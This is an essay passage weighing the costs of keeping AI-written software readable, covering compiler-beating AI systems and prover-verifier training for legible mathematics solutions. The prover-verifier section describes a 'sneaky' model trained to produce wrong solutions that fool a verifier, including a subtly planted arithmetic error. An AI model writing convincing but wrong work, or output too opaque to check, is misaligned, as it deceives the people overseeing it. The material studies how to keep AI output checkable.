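A better reason to drop source code would be the speed that Musk promised. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, worked through an example that shows how much speed programmers can gain without leaving source code. They multiplied two matrices, which are square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The simplest program has three nested loops around one line:

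```
C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j]
```

They then improved it in steps:

| Version | Seconds | Times faster than the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 |
| C, with the work shared among 18 processor cores | 69.8 | 7.8 |
| The same, splitting the matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.80 | 18.4 |
| The same, with the compiler told to handle several numbers at once | 1.10 | 3.5 |
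| The same, with special functions for particular processor instructions | 0.41 | 2.7 |

Every version in the table is source code. The sixth is about 23,000 times faster than the Python version, and a competent C programmer could still follow it. The last version is harder to read because each special function stands for one instruction of a particular family of processors. It saves another 0.69 seconds, compared with the original running time of seven hours. A company that multiplies matrices all day would still want it, because it would need fewer than half as many computers.

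Some large speedups hardly affect readability. In a version of the exercise that FastCode publishes for students, swapping the order of two loops makes the C program 6.5 times faster, because the processor then reads the numbers in the order they are stored in memory. Other speedups make code longer and more complicated. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Leiserson warns students that making code fast tends to make it unreadable.

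A simple calculation limits what an AI could still gain by writing this binary directly. Each of the 4,096² results needs 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, so the whole job takes

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations.

The computer can do at most 836 billion of these operations a second, so even a perfect binary would need 0.16 seconds. The fastest version in the table takes 0.41 seconds. Bypassing source code could therefore make that version at most 2.5 times faster, whereas improving the source code made the program over 60,000 times faster. Cleverer methods of multiplying matrices use fewer operations, but people can write those in source code too.

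The example favors source code somewhat, because it starts from slow Python and ends with a task that compilers handle well. For a program that experts have already tuned, a factor of 2.5 would be a large gain. OpenAI's kernels, which its own engineers couldn't explain, are probably in that position.

### Improving on the compiler

In 2023 Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that AI could find small improvements below the level of source code. Their system, AlphaDev, treated writing a sorting routine as a game in which each move added one machine instruction. It earned points for correctness and speed.

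One of AlphaDev's discoveries concerns finding the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, when an earlier step has already ensured that B ≤ C. The usual routine calculates min(A, B, C), but AlphaDev's calculates only min(A, B), which gives the same answer because C can't be smaller than B. This removed one of the routine's 18 instructions. Programs sort short lists so often that such savings add up.

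The researchers translated AlphaDev's routines from machine code back into C++ and submitted them to LLVM's standard C++ library, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted them. DeepMind reported gains of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Because the routines are now C++ source code, people can maintain them, check the trick with B and C by reading it, and compile them for processors AlphaDev never worked with.

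In 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, had made FlashAttention 32% faster by editing a compiler's intermediate form of the program, which few people ever read. FlashAttention does much of the computation inside language models. They tested each change on random inputs, then had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input. Expert review was practical for one heavily used program, but it would not be for all the software AI writes.

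Anjiang Wei and colleagues tested a model more directly against a compiler in 2025. They trained a fairly small model (7 billion parameters) to rewrite the assembly language that GCC produced at its third level of optimisation. The rewritten programs ran 1.47 times as fast on average, and 96% passed their tests. This is good evidence that models can find speed improvements that compilers miss. But the model started from GCC's output, so it supplemented the compiler rather than replacing it. A compiler that failed 4% of the time would also be disastrous, and some programs that pass their tests may still be wrong, as happened with reconstructed code.

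The failures matter less if people keep the source code. They can then compare the fast version with GCC's, or use automatic tools to prove that it does only what the source allows, as the seL4 researchers did with GCC's binary. If a check fails, they can ship GCC's version and lose only some speed.

### Training for correct answers alone

Shavit expects models rewarded only for results to write unreadable code. In 2024, OpenAI tested something similar with school mathematics instead of software.

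Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve word problems and rewarded it only when the final answer was right. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions got longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors with this model's solutions as with those from a less heavily trained model.

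To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues made training into a contest between this model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do.

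The next verifier trains on the new solutions as well, so old tricks stop working. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 9 × 5 = 36. By the third round, it made an error that a hurried reader could easily miss: it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and reached 75.

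After this training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as they could at the start, but the model had gained about half as much accuracy as when it trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two accuracies as 60% and 80%.

The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to read. If the same is true of code, a program could satisfy an AI reviewer as capable as its author and still be unreadable to people. A company that wants readable code might do better to train its model against a weaker reviewer.

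Kim and Lee think that much of the accuracy lost in making solutions checkable comes from training one model to do two jobs. They trained one model, the solver, only to find correct answers, then trained another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained for both jobs, as in the 2024 experiment, got 22.3% right.

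That is encouraging, but the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also point out that their single model couldn't reason privately before writing its solution, which may explain part of the tax. Current models usually reason first, so they may already avoid some of it.

The rewriting method only partly carries over to software. Kim and Lee counted a rewritten solution as faithful if it reached the solver's answer, and 99.8% did. Unlike a mathematics problem, which has one answer, a program has a result for every input, so a readable rewrite could match the original on all the tests and differ on other inputs. The easiest fix is to compile and ship the readable version. The unreadable original is then worth keeping only if it runs noticeably faster.

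### The costs by layer

| Layer | Kind of cost | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and proof | Running time | 15% to 20% for seL4, when GCC optimised less so that tools could check all its output | Measured |
| | Effort | About 20 person-years for seL4 | Measured |
| | Effort if AI writes the proof | Far less | Conjecture for whole systems |
| Source code | Running time | An average factor of 1.47 against GCC, and at most 2.5 for the matrix program | Measured for GCC, calculated for the matrices |
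| | Tokens | 4.5% to 8.4% of an agent's output on short problems | Measured |
| | Training | 20 points of accuracy in school mathematics | Measured |
| | Training for code | Unknown | Conjecture |
| Formatting | Tokens | 13% to 15% of a file in Java, C# or C++, and 4% in Python | Measured |
| Build chain | Running time | Slightly slower programs where developers give up optimisations that vary between builds | Conjecture |
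| | Build effort | Nearly 13 years of patches before Debian's rule, and about 17 hours to build NixOS from a readable seed | Measured |

Requiring source code makes programs run slower only if people also refuse to let AI improve the binary afterwards. Someone can keep the source code and ship a faster binary, but then has to check that the two agree. Readable code uses too few extra tokens to affect whether it should be required, and tools can already remove most of the overhead from formatting.

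Training is the largest uncertainty, because the 20-point loss was in mathematics and nobody knows whether it would be the same for code. The loss may be smaller for code, because models learn from a vast amount of code that people wrote to be read, and they seem to use names and functions to keep track of their own work. An AI company could find out by training two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, rewarding one only for code that works and the other also for code that a smaller model can check. Human reviewers would then look for planted faults in programs from both.
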